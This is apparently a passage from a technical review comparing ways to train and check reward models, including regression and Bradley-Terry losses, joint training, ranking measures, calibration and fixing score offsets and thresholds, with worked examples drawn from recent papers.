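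| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Plain Bradley-Terry training scored 1.5 points lower than regression on helpfulness. Scaling each pair's loss by the strength of the preference closed most of that gap, because it uses information that the plain loss discards. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two approaches perform about equally well, and that using all the information in the annotations matters more than the choice between them.

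The remaining 0.3 points could easily be noise. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so a score of 93% has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and averaging categories of different sizes makes the error larger. When Wang and colleagues retrained their two-stage model without the 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, less than half a percent of the data, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3.

The comparison has other imperfections. The regression models trained for two epochs and the Bradley-Terry models for one, because a second epoch made the Bradley-Terry models overfit. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose among saved versions of each model, which probably inflates all the scores slightly.

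Training on ratings and then on preferences worked better than training on either alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to complementary information in the two kinds of label, and one of their controls supports this explanation. When they replaced the preferences in the second stage with comparisons derived from the ratings, the model scored 92.9, no better than its 93.0 before that stage. The second stage therefore helped because it added new human judgements, not because it changed the loss.

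Reversing the stages gave 92.2, worse than regression alone. The Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, while the helpfulness ratings ranged from 0 to 4, so regression began with very large errors.

The 94.1 in the last row comes from extrapolation, which moves the weights further in the direction the second stage moved them. Wang and colleagues tried nearly 30 extrapolation factors, so part of the extra 0.4 points may be luck.

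They also trained a model that is pairwise in the other sense, meaning that it reads both answers together and picks the better one. It scored 90.0, below every model in the table. On these data, scoring each answer separately worked better than reading the two together, by a larger margin than the one between the best version of each loss.

### Forty smaller models

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with the same ratings and preferences on 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, but got a very different result. Regression did better on 37 of the 40, with an average RewardBench score of 75.6, compared with 62.6 for plain Bradley-Terry training. They recommend regression wherever ratings are available.

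A gap of 13 points is far too large to be noise, but the experiment changed much more than the loss:

- **Information per prompt.** Regression used ten averaged ratings, covering five qualities of each of two answers. The Bradley-Terry loss used one bit, without the preference strengths that had been worth 1.2 points to Wang and colleagues.
- **Length of training.** Regression trained for two epochs on about 20,000 answers, and Bradley-Terry for one epoch on 6,766 pairs. At 64 examples per update, that is roughly 600 updates compared with 106.
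- **Weights tuned on preferences.** RewardBench needs a single score per answer, so Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weighting of the five ratings that put the most held-out preference pairs in the right order. The regression models therefore benefited from comparisons too.
- **Missing near-ties.** The preference data exclude pairs without a clear winner, while the regression data include the answers from those pairs.

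Some of the Bradley-Terry models seem to have barely learned the task. On ordinary chat, RewardBench's easiest category, all 40 regression models scored between 84% and 98%, but the Bradley-Terry version of Falcon3-7B scored 50.6%, about the same as guessing. Wang and colleagues' plain Bradley-Terry model scored 97.5% on that category, so the loss doesn't prevent a model from learning it. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training, which may be a real disadvantage of the loss on a small data set. The results are much weaker evidence of what the loss can achieve when training goes well.

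Their scores don't support their further suggestion that the gap shrinks as models get stronger, which would reconcile their results with the near-tie at 70 billion parameters. Regression leads by an average of 5 points on the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, and by 19 points on the eleven with at least 8 billion. On the largest model, Falcon3-10B, it leads by 28 points. The differences in labels and training are more likely than model size to explain the conflict with Wang and colleagues' results.

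The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. With regression, the weakest of the 40 base models scored 53.9 and the strongest 88.1. Even among models of similar size, replacing the usual Llama 3 model with the best alternative improved scores by 3% to 14%.

### Training on both losses at once

A developer with both kinds of label doesn't have to use them in sequence. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains one network with two output layers, which its authors call heads. The network turns each answer into a representation $h$. One head computes a single score $u\cdot h$, which training compares between answers, and the other computes a list of scores $Vh$, one for each rated quality. Training minimizes the sum of the two losses:

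$$L=-\frac{1}{m}\sum\log\sigma\big(u\cdot(h_w-h_l)\big)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert Vh_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the list of ratings for answer $i$. The comparisons and the ratings can come from different data sets. After training, the developer can use the pairwise score, the average of the predicted ratings, or a mixture of the two.

#### Why the losses might help each other

The paper's first argument is that accurate scores imply accurate win probabilities. The logistic function never rises more steeply than 1/4, so an error in the score gap causes at most a quarter as large an error in the predicted probability. The error in the gap is the difference between the errors on the two answers. If those errors average zero and are uncorrelated, the root-mean-square size of their difference is $\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}$, which gives

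$$\text{average error in win probability}\le\tfrac14\sqrt{2\,\text{MSE}}.$$

For example, an MSE of 0.5 limits the average error to 0.25. The paper states the bound without the assumption about the errors, but the bound must then be $\sqrt2$ times as large, because the two errors might always have opposite signs.

The implication holds in only one direction. In the four-solution example, all of evaluator A's score gaps were exact, but its MSE was 9. The bound is therefore 1.06, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. The argument gives a reason to expect ratings to help the pairwise head, but not to expect comparisons to help the rating head.

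For that direction, the paper proves that under joint training the average predicted rating $r_m$ and the pairwise score $r_s$ satisfy

$$r_m\ge c\,r_s-\varepsilon,$$

where $c$ is not negative if ratings and preferences are positively correlated. The paper concludes that a high pairwise score guarantees respectable ratings. But any two linear functions of a bounded representation satisfy an inequality like this if $\varepsilon$ is large enough, so the guarantee means little without evidence that $\varepsilon$ is small. Nor does a higher lower bound for one answer mean that its actual rating is higher.

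A second, more persuasive theorem shows that, with enough data, joint training gives both heads a lower MSE than separate training does, because the two data sets together determine the shared parameters more precisely than one can. This assumes that the same network parameters are right for both tasks, which is plausible if ratings and preferences mostly measure the same thing.

#### What joint training achieved

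The paper tested this on RewardBench with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The 400,000 comparisons came with ratings from UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by GPT models, and the 40,000 came with human ratings from HelpSteer2.

| Comparisons used | Regression alone | Rating head, joint | Bradley-Terry alone | Pairwise head, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 50.6 | 63.6 | 68.2 | 72.8 |
| 40,000 | 55.8 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 71.0 |

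With Mistral 7B as the base model, the rating head improved from 76.3 to 80.7 with the larger data sets and from 66.0 to 79.9 with the smaller ones.

These gains combine the effects of a second loss and more data, because each single-loss model was trained on only one of the two data sets. A useful control would be to convert the additional ratings into comparisons and train the Bradley-Terry model on those as well. If that model improved as much, the second loss would be unnecessary.

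The single-loss columns also show that unmatched comparisons can be misleading. Bradley-Terry training beats regression here by 8 to 18 points, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues found regression slightly ahead with the same small Gemma model. Part of the discrepancy may come from how each team combined the ratings. Ahrabian and colleagues tuned the weights on preferences, while the joint-training paper probably gave every quality equal weight, which rewards verbosity as much as correctness. On HelpSteer2, the Gemma regression model scored 64.6 with the tuned weights and 55.8 in the joint-training paper. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 77.6 and 66.0.

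In the paper's most striking result, a jointly trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0, just above the 88.8 of a 70-billion-parameter regression model that also learned from HelpSteer2. The smaller model trained on 40,000 comparisons as well as the ratings, and it used comparisons to learn how to weight the different qualities. The larger one used an older base model, Llama 3. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on the same five ratings, it scored 92.4. The result is good evidence that 40,000 comparisons can make up for a much smaller network, but not that joint training makes a 7B model as good as the best 70B one.

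#### Tests under over-optimization

A reward model can rank a benchmark's answers well and still fail when a system optimizes for its scores. To test for this, the paper used reward models to train a small Gemma policy and to select the best of up to 405 answers. It measured true quality with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a large collection of preferences, instead of human judges.

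When the reward model's training data and the test prompts came from the same collection, the true quality of the policy trained on the ordinary Bradley-Terry model rose slowly and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With the joint model, true quality rose throughout. Similarly, when reward models based on Gemma selected the answers, choosing from more answers lowered true quality with the ordinary model and raised it with the joint one.

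The authors expected over-optimization to be worse when the prompts came from a different source. With reward models based on Mistral 7B, the ordinary model didn't clearly fail in that setting, but the joint model still achieved higher true quality.

Averaging the scores of two separately trained models was less reliable. It helped when training the policy, but in best-of-N it did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the weak regression model made the average less accurate. This suggests that sharing a network is important and that having two scores isn't enough. The proposed explanation for the benefit of ratings is that it is harder for a policy to exploit several qualities at once. The joint model's additional training data could also explain some of the benefit.

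### Classifying answers as winners or losers

A reward model that only has to choose among answers just needs to get their order right, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* calls "order consistency". The Bradley-Terry loss is one way to train for this, and the paper proposes a simpler one:

1. Split each comparison into two separate examples, and label the preferred answer 1 and the other 0.
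2. Train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single prompt and answer.
3. If $p$ is the predicted probability of winning, use $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ as the score.

The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent. When every pair is equally common, ranking answers by this win rate gives the same order as ranking them by Bradley-Terry scores. Each comparison within a prompt produces one winner and one loser, so the labels average 0.5 for every prompt. This removes the offset from the labels without a pairwise loss. Unlike the pairwise loss, the method doesn't automatically cancel mistakes that the evaluator makes on both answers to a prompt, but it works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

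The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee that an evaluator will mostly agree with the true rewards if it agrees with the annotators on more than 85% of comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, annotators label only 67.5% of pairs correctly, so even a perfect evaluator would agree with them only that often. The guarantee therefore applies only when the labels are fairly accurate.

#### Noisy labels

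The experiments used answers from three language models and a fine-tuned version of each, with prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets. Existing reward models provided the true rewards, and simulated annotators compared the answers, with a controlled amount of noise in their judgments. The researchers trained small evaluators on fixed representations of the answers and judged each evaluator by the true reward of the answer it selected from 500.

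Classification generally did better than Bradley-Terry training. It remained better as the number of comparisons rose from 5,000 to 40,000, and its results worsened less as the share of wrong labels rose towards 38%. Bradley-Terry evaluators did better only when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

A method that ignored the pairing often picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry loss did. This is surprising because the simulated annotators made mistakes exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and its loss is the maximum-likelihood choice for such data. However, maximum likelihood is only guaranteed to be the most precise method in large samples, and even 40,000 noisy comparisons may be too few for a flexible network.

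These results show that an evaluator can learn a good ranking from comparisons without a pairwise loss, at least when the evaluator is small and the labels are simulated. The paper's results might not hold when developers train a whole language model. They also don't show how either method compares with regression, because the main experiments had no evaluator trained with MSE.

#### Comparing answers to different prompts

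The paper also questions the practice of comparing only answers to the same prompt. Two answers from one language model to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make most of their mistakes on such pairs. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality. The paper proves that cross-prompt comparisons have fewer labelling errors on average, assuming that the rewards for each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution of the same shape and that annotators make fewer mistakes when the rewards are further apart.

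For example, if rewards vary as much between prompts as within them, drawing the two answers from different prompts doubles the variance of the difference in their rewards. By the paper's figures, this would raise the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

Cross-prompt comparisons led to better selections in the experiments. Two artificial data sets, built from ten answers per prompt, help explain why. When each pair contained the two middle-ranked answers, training within prompts often failed to produce a useful evaluator, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When each pair contained the best and worst answers, cross-prompt pairs made little difference. The gaps between answers in randomly chosen pairs were similar to those in the middle-ranked pairs, so the problem is probably common in practice.

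This seems to conflict with the usual reason for pairing within groups, which is that comparisons across groups mostly teach the evaluator the groups' offsets. Some of the improvement in label accuracy does concern offsets, which don't help the evaluator choose among answers to one prompt. But a clean label on a wide gap can also teach it which features make an answer good, and in these experiments that evidently mattered more.

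It is less clear that people could supply such labels. The simulated annotators compared two numbers, so comparing an answer about tax law with a poem was as easy for them as comparing two answers about tax law. A person might find the first comparison much harder, or prefer the more interesting prompt. An easier way to get wider gaps is to collect more varied answers to each prompt, for example from several language models, although a reward model may then learn to recognize which model wrote an answer.

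### Learning ratings from comparisons

Another compromise between the two losses is to output a rating but train it on comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) asks a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 9 and reads the probability it gives to each digit, instead of adding a new scoring layer. If $p_w(k)$ and $p_l(k)$ are the probabilities of rating $k$ for the better and the worse answer, the predicted probability that the better answer gets the higher rating is

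$$P(w\text{ beats }l)=\sum_{k=1}^{9}p_w(k)\sum_{j<k}p_l(j).$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the better answer gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, while the worse answer is equally likely to get a 6 or a 4. A 7 is always higher than the worse answer's rating and a 5 is higher half the time, so the probability is $0.6+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. The evaluator scores a single answer by its average rating, which is 6.2 for the better answer and 5 for the worse one.

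A distribution of ratings can represent uncertainty or disagreement, which a single score can't. The scale also has fixed ends, so scores can't grow without limit. But comparisons alone don't determine what a 7 means, so a model trained only on them could rate two poor answers 7 and 3.

To give the ratings a meaning, the paper adds a second kind of label to some of the data. Annotators mark answers as bad, normal or good, and training steers the ratings of those answers towards 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 respectively. Developers can mix these labels with ordinary comparisons, so they don't have to label every answer.

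On the same 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered results by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the benchmark. A separate experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model to judge role-playing answers. The model's overall score combined pairwise accuracy with how often its top and bottom choices were suitable.

| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
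|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The ordinal loss did almost exactly as well as Bradley-Terry with a margin, and the quality labels brought a larger improvement. But on the 32-billion-parameter model, the labels lowered the RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9, while the average on three other benchmarks rose from 68.5 to 68.9. According to the paper, the drop was due to errors in the quality labels for general data. An AI model produced most of those labels, whereas people labelled the role-play data more carefully. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, better labels mattered more than a different way of scoring pairs.

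### Why search gives a different picture

Ranking losses beat regression in nearly all the planning tests, often by a wide margin, but the two were almost tied in the best-matched comparison of reward models. One likely reason is that the labels have different ranges. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4 and average several people's judgements, so no single label can dominate MSE. In planning, the label is the remaining cost, which can be large, rises further on the harder test problems, and is infinite in a dead end.

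The early experiments by Christiano and colleagues fit this explanation. Comparisons had a clear advantage on the robot tasks but not on the Atari games, where clipping limited the range of the rewards. The researchers note that clipping would not have worked for the robots, because learning those tasks depended on the relative sizes of the rewards. A five-point rating scale also limits the range of the labels, but it still records how much better one answer is than another.

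The training data also differ. Chrestien and colleagues' ranking loss had more examples than regression because it could learn from states whose remaining cost was unknown. In HelpSteer2, every compared answer also has ratings, so the Bradley-Terry models had fewer answers than regression once unclear preferences were removed.

Reward models also have less to gain from dropping offsets, because they can learn much of the offset from the prompt. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt, far fewer than the 64 that Lee and colleagues needed for a consistent benefit.

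Finally, the tests measure different things. A planning search repeatedly uses its heuristic to choose among many states, and a few bad choices can use up the time limit. On RewardBench, a reward model makes one choice between two answers, and the strongest models already get more than 90% right, which leaves little room for either loss to outperform the other. Selecting the best of several hundred answers would be closer to search, but none of these studies ran that test on regression and Bradley-Terry models with matched data.

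## Checking the evaluator and giving its scores a scale

Benchmarks such as RewardBench report how often an evaluator puts two candidates in the right order, but most applications pick from more than two. A developer should therefore also test the evaluator on the decision it will support, using groups of candidates that played no part in training. Four measures are common:

- Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in the right order.
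- Kendall's tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1 when there are no ties, so it adds no information.
- Precision among the top $k$ is the share of the evaluator's $k$ highest-scoring candidates that are truly among the best $k$.
- Regret is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the one the evaluator picks.

### Equal accuracy, different choices

Here are two new evaluators for the four solutions from the earlier example:

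| | True score | Evaluator C | Evaluator D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Solution 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Solution 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Solution 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Kendall's tau | | 0 | 0 |
| Precision among the top 1 | | 0 | 1 |
| Precision among the top 2 | | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Regret | | 7 | 0 |

Evaluators C and D both have a pairwise accuracy no better than guessing. D still picks the best solution, while C picks the worst because all of its mistakes come from overrating solution 4.

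Real benchmarks leave almost as much room for disagreement. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on prompts with four answers in different styles, only one of which suited the request. The best model that scores answers separately ordered 70% of pairs correctly and picked the right answer for 49% of prompts. Each prompt has three pairs, one for each wrong answer, so the model made an average of 0.9 mistakes per prompt. With that many mistakes, it could have picked the right answer for anywhere from 10% of prompts, if the mistakes were spread as widely as possible, to 70%, if they always came three at a time.

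Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The same model kept its ranking of the four answers across all three wordings in 58% of cases. A much larger language model that ranked all four answers at once had nearly the same accuracy on both measures, but kept its ranking in only 16% of cases. Rewording some test prompts is an easy way to find this kind of instability.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that a small pairwise error does not guarantee small regret. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is terrible but gets the highest score, and the evaluator makes no other mistakes. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.8%, but it picks a terrible answer about 10% of the time with best-of-100 and about 63% of the time with best-of-1,000. The test should therefore use the same number of candidates as the application.

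Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts best-of-N results. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels. Each model in turn supplied the "true" scores, while the other nine selected answers. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the quality of its selections was 0.75, but selection quality could still differ considerably between models with similar accuracy. Real evaluators probably differ more, because they vary in their systematic errors as well as in the amount of label noise.

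Accuracy predicted the outcome better when the test set had more answers per prompt, even with the same total number of labels. For best-of-N, the most informative pairs had a winner from the middle of the ranking and a loser from further down.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N. When training a policy, the spread of the scores also matters, so a perfect ranking is not always optimal.

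### Which measure predicts good designs?

Tan and colleagues compared two measures of a surrogate's quality on designs outside its training data. One was MSE. The other was the area under the precision-coverage curve (AUPCC), which combines the precision among the top $k$ for every $k$:

1. Score $N$ test designs with the surrogate.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $N$, calculate the precision among the top $k$.
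3. Plot that precision against the coverage, $k/N$, and join the points with straight lines.
4. Calculate the area under the curve.

For evaluator C, the precisions are 0, 1/2, 2/3 and 1, which gives an area of 0.42. Evaluator D has the same precisions except that the first is 1, which raises the area to 0.54. A perfect ranking of four designs has an area of 0.75, because the curve starts at a coverage of 1/4. With many designs, a perfect ranking scores close to 1 and a random one scores about 0.5.

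Tan and colleagues trained 40 surrogates per task, using five existing methods with eight random seeds each. They tested each surrogate on high-scoring designs left out of training, then used it to search for new designs. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the true score of the best design found. A positive correlation means that surrogates that did better on the measure also tended to find better designs.

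| Task | MSE | AUPCC |
|---|---|---|
| D'Kitty (robot body) | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| TF-Bind-8 (DNA sequence) | −0.24 | 0.52 |

On TF-Bind-8, surrogates with lower MSE found slightly worse designs. Across all five tasks, the correlation with design quality was 0.36 higher on average for AUPCC than for MSE. This is good evidence against choosing a surrogate by its MSE, although the 40 surrogates came from only five methods, which differ in other ways besides how well they rank designs.

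The test also requires true scores for designs better than any in the training data, which a developer doesn't have. The developer can instead hold out the best labelled designs, train on the others, and check how well the surrogate ranks the held-out ones. AUPCC gives every $k$ equal weight, so a laboratory that always tests 128 designs might do better to measure precision among the top 128.

### What the pairwise loss leaves undetermined

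All of these measures except MSE use only the order of the evaluator's scores, so an evaluator can do well on the order-based measures even if its scores mean nothing on their own.

Comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine the offset of that prompt's scores, so a fixed threshold is arbitrary. If a developer accepts every answer that scores above 0, adding 100 to all the scores for one prompt could make every answer to it pass without changing the training loss.

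Statisticians usually fix the offset by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, requires the scores to sum to zero. This makes the scores unique but adds no information about quality, since the scores of a set of terrible candidates would also sum to zero.

In practice, the offsets aren't random, because a network computes them from parameters that all prompts share. The network might give higher scores to prompts with better answers, but the loss doesn't ensure this. The only way to find out is to compare scores with ratings across prompts.

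The scale has a different origin. Suppose a judge perceives the true gap $q_i-q_j$ plus logistic noise of scale $\tau$. The probability of preferring $i$ is then

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{q_i-q_j}{\tau}\right),$$

so the fitted score gap is the true gap divided by $\tau$. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the Bradley-Terry model as the special case with a noise scale of 1. If the true gap is 2, careful judges with $\tau=0.5$ produce a fitted gap of 4, while careless judges with $\tau=2$ produce a gap of 1. The scores therefore measure quality in units of the judges' noise, and a new group of labellers can change the scale without any change in the candidates.

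With a hinge loss, the margin sets the scale of the scores. Doubling the margin and all the scores doubles the loss for every pair, so the best scores for a margin of 2 are twice the best scores for a margin of 1.

Held-out comparisons are enough to check the scale. An evaluator is calibrated if candidates to which it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measures this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the difference between the mean prediction and the actual win rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. If the evaluator predicts a 90% win rate for 100 pairs but the actual rate is 80%, and correctly predicts a 60% win rate for another 300 pairs, the error is $0.25\times0.10=0.025$.

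One test of calibration on RewardBench 2 turned each reward model's scores for four answers into the probability that each answer is best. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, and this relationship was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Adding a constant to all four scores doesn't change these probabilities, so even a model that is perfectly calibrated in this sense can have an arbitrary offset in its scores for each prompt.

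If the gaps between scores are too wide, dividing every score by a constant can correct them. For example, a gap of 3 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 95%. If the actual rate is 82%, the gap should be about 1.5, so the developer could halve the scores.

### Do image reward models measure absolute quality?

Some recent work on image generation describes scores trained with a pairwise loss as absolute. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, use the pairwise logistic loss to train a model that scores one image at a time. They say that such models provide "absolute quality assessments suitable for thresholding, filtering, and reference-free RL". *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, describes a model trained with this loss as giving each image an "absolute score in isolation".

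The architecture of these models lets them score a single image, but the scores aren't absolute because the loss depends only on gaps between scores. The model in *ReinDriveGen* outputs scores between 0 and 1, which limits how far the offsets can drift but doesn't give 0.5 a fixed meaning.

Su and colleagues have a better case than most, because about a quarter of their training pairs show one image with two prompts, one of which describes it correctly. These pairs compare scores across prompts. If they linked all the prompts, only one constant would remain undetermined for the whole data set. However, the pairs come from different data sets than the human preferences, so most of the prompts in the preference data remain unlinked. They also teach the model which description fits an image better, not whether the image is good enough.

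The experiments don't settle the question, because Su and colleagues tested their model on held-out pairs, on selecting the best of up to 50 images, and on reinforcement learning, but never with a threshold. Their preference data originally included absolute ratings, which they discarded to train on comparisons alone. They could have tested the claim directly by checking whether prompts with higher average ratings also had higher average scores.

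The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) takes the opposite view. It reports better images from a reward model trained on ratings from 1 to 5, and argues that comparisons "only capture which is better".

### Repairs, from cheapest to most expensive

**Standardizing the outputs** requires no new labels. The developer subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, which keeps scores in a convenient range and makes it easier to swap one evaluator for another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists subtracting a running mean, a version of this method, among the usual remedies for reward models. But subtracting a single mean for all prompts does not remove the differences between their offsets. Subtracting a separate mean for each prompt does remove them, but it also gives every prompt an average score of zero, however bad its answers are. The penalty on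 squared scores that Wen and colleagues add to their training loss has a similar effect, because for any fixed set of gaps between scores, the penalty is smallest when the scores in a group average zero.

**A reference answer for each prompt** removes that prompt's offset. Subtracting the reference's score from every other score leaves only gaps, so a positive result means that the evaluator prefers the answer to the reference. If the reference is barely acceptable, zero becomes a meaningful threshold. With a rating $y_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference, the scores can also return to the rating scale:

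$$\text{corrected score}=s-s_{\text{ref}}+y_{\text{ref}}$$

Evaluator A scored the four solutions 12, 10, 9 and 5, each 3 too high. If someone gives solution 3 its true score of 6, the correction is $6-9=-3$. Adding this to all four scores gives 9, 7, 6 and 2, so a single rating is enough to make them all correct.

This worked perfectly because A's only error was its offset. Evaluator B scored the solutions 8, 6.4, 6.6 and 2. Using solution 2 as the reference adds 0.6 to each score, which raises B's MSE from 0.43 to 0.49 and leaves solutions 2 and 3 in the wrong order. Any error in the reference's score or rating shifts every score in the group, so a few references are safer than one. *Think Before You Score* (2026) similarly warns that rewards based on comparisons with references depend on which references the developer chooses.

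**Fitting a curve to rated candidates** can correct the scale too. If A's scores were doubled to 24, 20, 18 and 10, one rating would no longer be enough, but ratings for solutions 1 and 4 would determine the line $0.5s-3$, which recovers all four true scores. For accept-or-reject labels, the usual choice is a logistic curve, $\sigma(as+b)$, which turns a score into the probability that a candidate is acceptable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that applications such as safety filters need an extra step of this kind, because a Bradley-Terry score is not a probability.

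When the shape of the curve is unknown, isotonic regression fits the best curve that never decreases. It sorts the candidates by score and averages neighbouring ratings wherever they are in the wrong order. Isotonic regression needs more ratings than a logistic curve, which has only two parameters.

No single increasing curve can repair offsets that differ between prompts. In an earlier example, solutions 1 and 2 answered one prompt and solutions 3 and 4 another, and the evaluator had every gap within a prompt right. Here is an isotonic fit to all four:

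| | Prompt | Evaluator's score | True score | Isotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 2 | First | −1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Solution 4 | Second | 0 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Solution 1 | First | 1 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Solution 3 | Second | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |

The fit gives solutions 2 and 4 the same score, although their true scores are 7 and 2. One rated reference per prompt would have recovered all four true scores.

**A ranking loss that stays calibrated** needs ratings throughout the training data. Thies and colleagues describe work on recommender systems that adds a calibration term to the ranking loss. The two terms can conflict. Suppose two candidates have a true gap of 1, and training minimizes the sum of their squared errors plus the pairwise logistic loss. The squared errors are lowest at a gap of 1, but the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the total is lowest at a gap of about 1.23. A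 soft label of $\sigma(y_i-y_j)$ removes the conflict, because the logistic loss is then also lowest at the labelled gap.

### Rejecting every candidate

The "neither" option of Rho and Lee, with its score fixed at zero, lets an evaluator learn from comparisons what is acceptable. For two answers with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, their model is

$$P(\text{choose 1})=\frac{e^{s_1}}{1+e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}},\qquad P(\text{neither})=\frac{1}{1+e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

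If two answers score 1 and −1, we would expect labellers to reject both 24% of the time. Adding 2 to both scores would cut this to 4%, so the labels now determine the scores' offset.

The frequency of "neither" is part of the evidence, and Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the data to make it less common. For example, if labellers choose "neither" 80% of the time and a developer drops enough of these labels to reduce their share to 50%, every score rises by $\ln 4\approx1.4$. An answer that labellers reject four times as often as they accept it would then score zero, the threshold.

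The threshold also has to rise with the number of candidates. Suppose 90% of the answers to difficult prompts score below zero. A single answer then passes 10% of the time, but the best of 32 passes 97% of the time. Rho and Lee choose the threshold $t_N$ for $N$ answers so that the best of them fails as often as a single answer did at zero:

$$F(t_N)^N=F(0)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of scores on difficult prompts that are at or below $t$. With $F(0)=0.9$ and $N=32$, $F(t_N)$ must be 0.9967, so only the top 0.3% of individual answers would pass. In their film-review experiment, generating answers in two batches with thresholds of this kind raised the share of accepted answers that were truly acceptable from 88% to 94%.

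A score of zero in this model means "good enough for this prompt". Labellers may expect more from a medical answer than from a limerick, so equal scores on different prompts may not mean equal quality. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the labels "bad", "normal" and "good", which could also be used to reject responses. If annotators apply these labels consistently, the standard for rejection would depend less on the prompt.

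### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| High pairwise accuracy but poor selections | The evaluator overrates a few bad candidates | Measure regret with as many candidates as the application uses |
| Good results on the test set but not on new candidates | The new candidates are better than, or unlike, the training data | Hold out the best labelled candidates and test the ranking on them |
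| Rankings change when someone rewords the prompt | The evaluator reacts to wording | Score several paraphrases of each test prompt |
| Nearly all answers pass on some prompts and fail on others | Arbitrary offsets | Compare average scores with average ratings for each prompt |
| Candidates win less often than their score gaps predict | The scale is too wide, often from training too long | Compare predicted and actual win rates on held-out pairs |
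| A curve fitted to ratings is nearly flat | Offsets differ between groups, or the order is wrong | Subtract a reference score in each group and fit again |
| More bad answers pass as the number of candidates grows | Selection favours overrated answers | Recalculate the threshold for the new number |
| An old threshold stops working after retraining | The offset or scale has changed | Score a fixed set of rated candidates with both versions |

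## Using the evaluator as a reward

Best-of-N uses only the order of the evaluator's scores. Training a policy on those scores also uses the differences between them, and it steadily changes the answers the evaluator scores.

In a typical training step, the algorithm takes several scored answers to one prompt and subtracts a baseline $b$, such as their average score, from each score to get the answer's "advantage". It then moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

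$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $y_i$ and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the policy writes it. Answers with positive advantages become more likely and the others become less likely. An advantage of 2 pulls twice as hard as an advantage of 1, so two reward models that rank every answer identically can still train different policies.

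### Same order, different speed

Suppose a policy can write a good, a mediocre, or a terrible answer to a prompt. At first it writes the good and mediocre answers about half the time each, and almost never writes the terrible one.

| | Good | Mediocre | Terrible | Reward variance at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model E | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Reward model F | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0.000025 |

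Reward models E and F both rank the answers perfectly, and their scores have the same range. But suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer and is trained with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1. It then needs about 66 steps to write the good answer 90% of the time under E, and about 6,600 under F.

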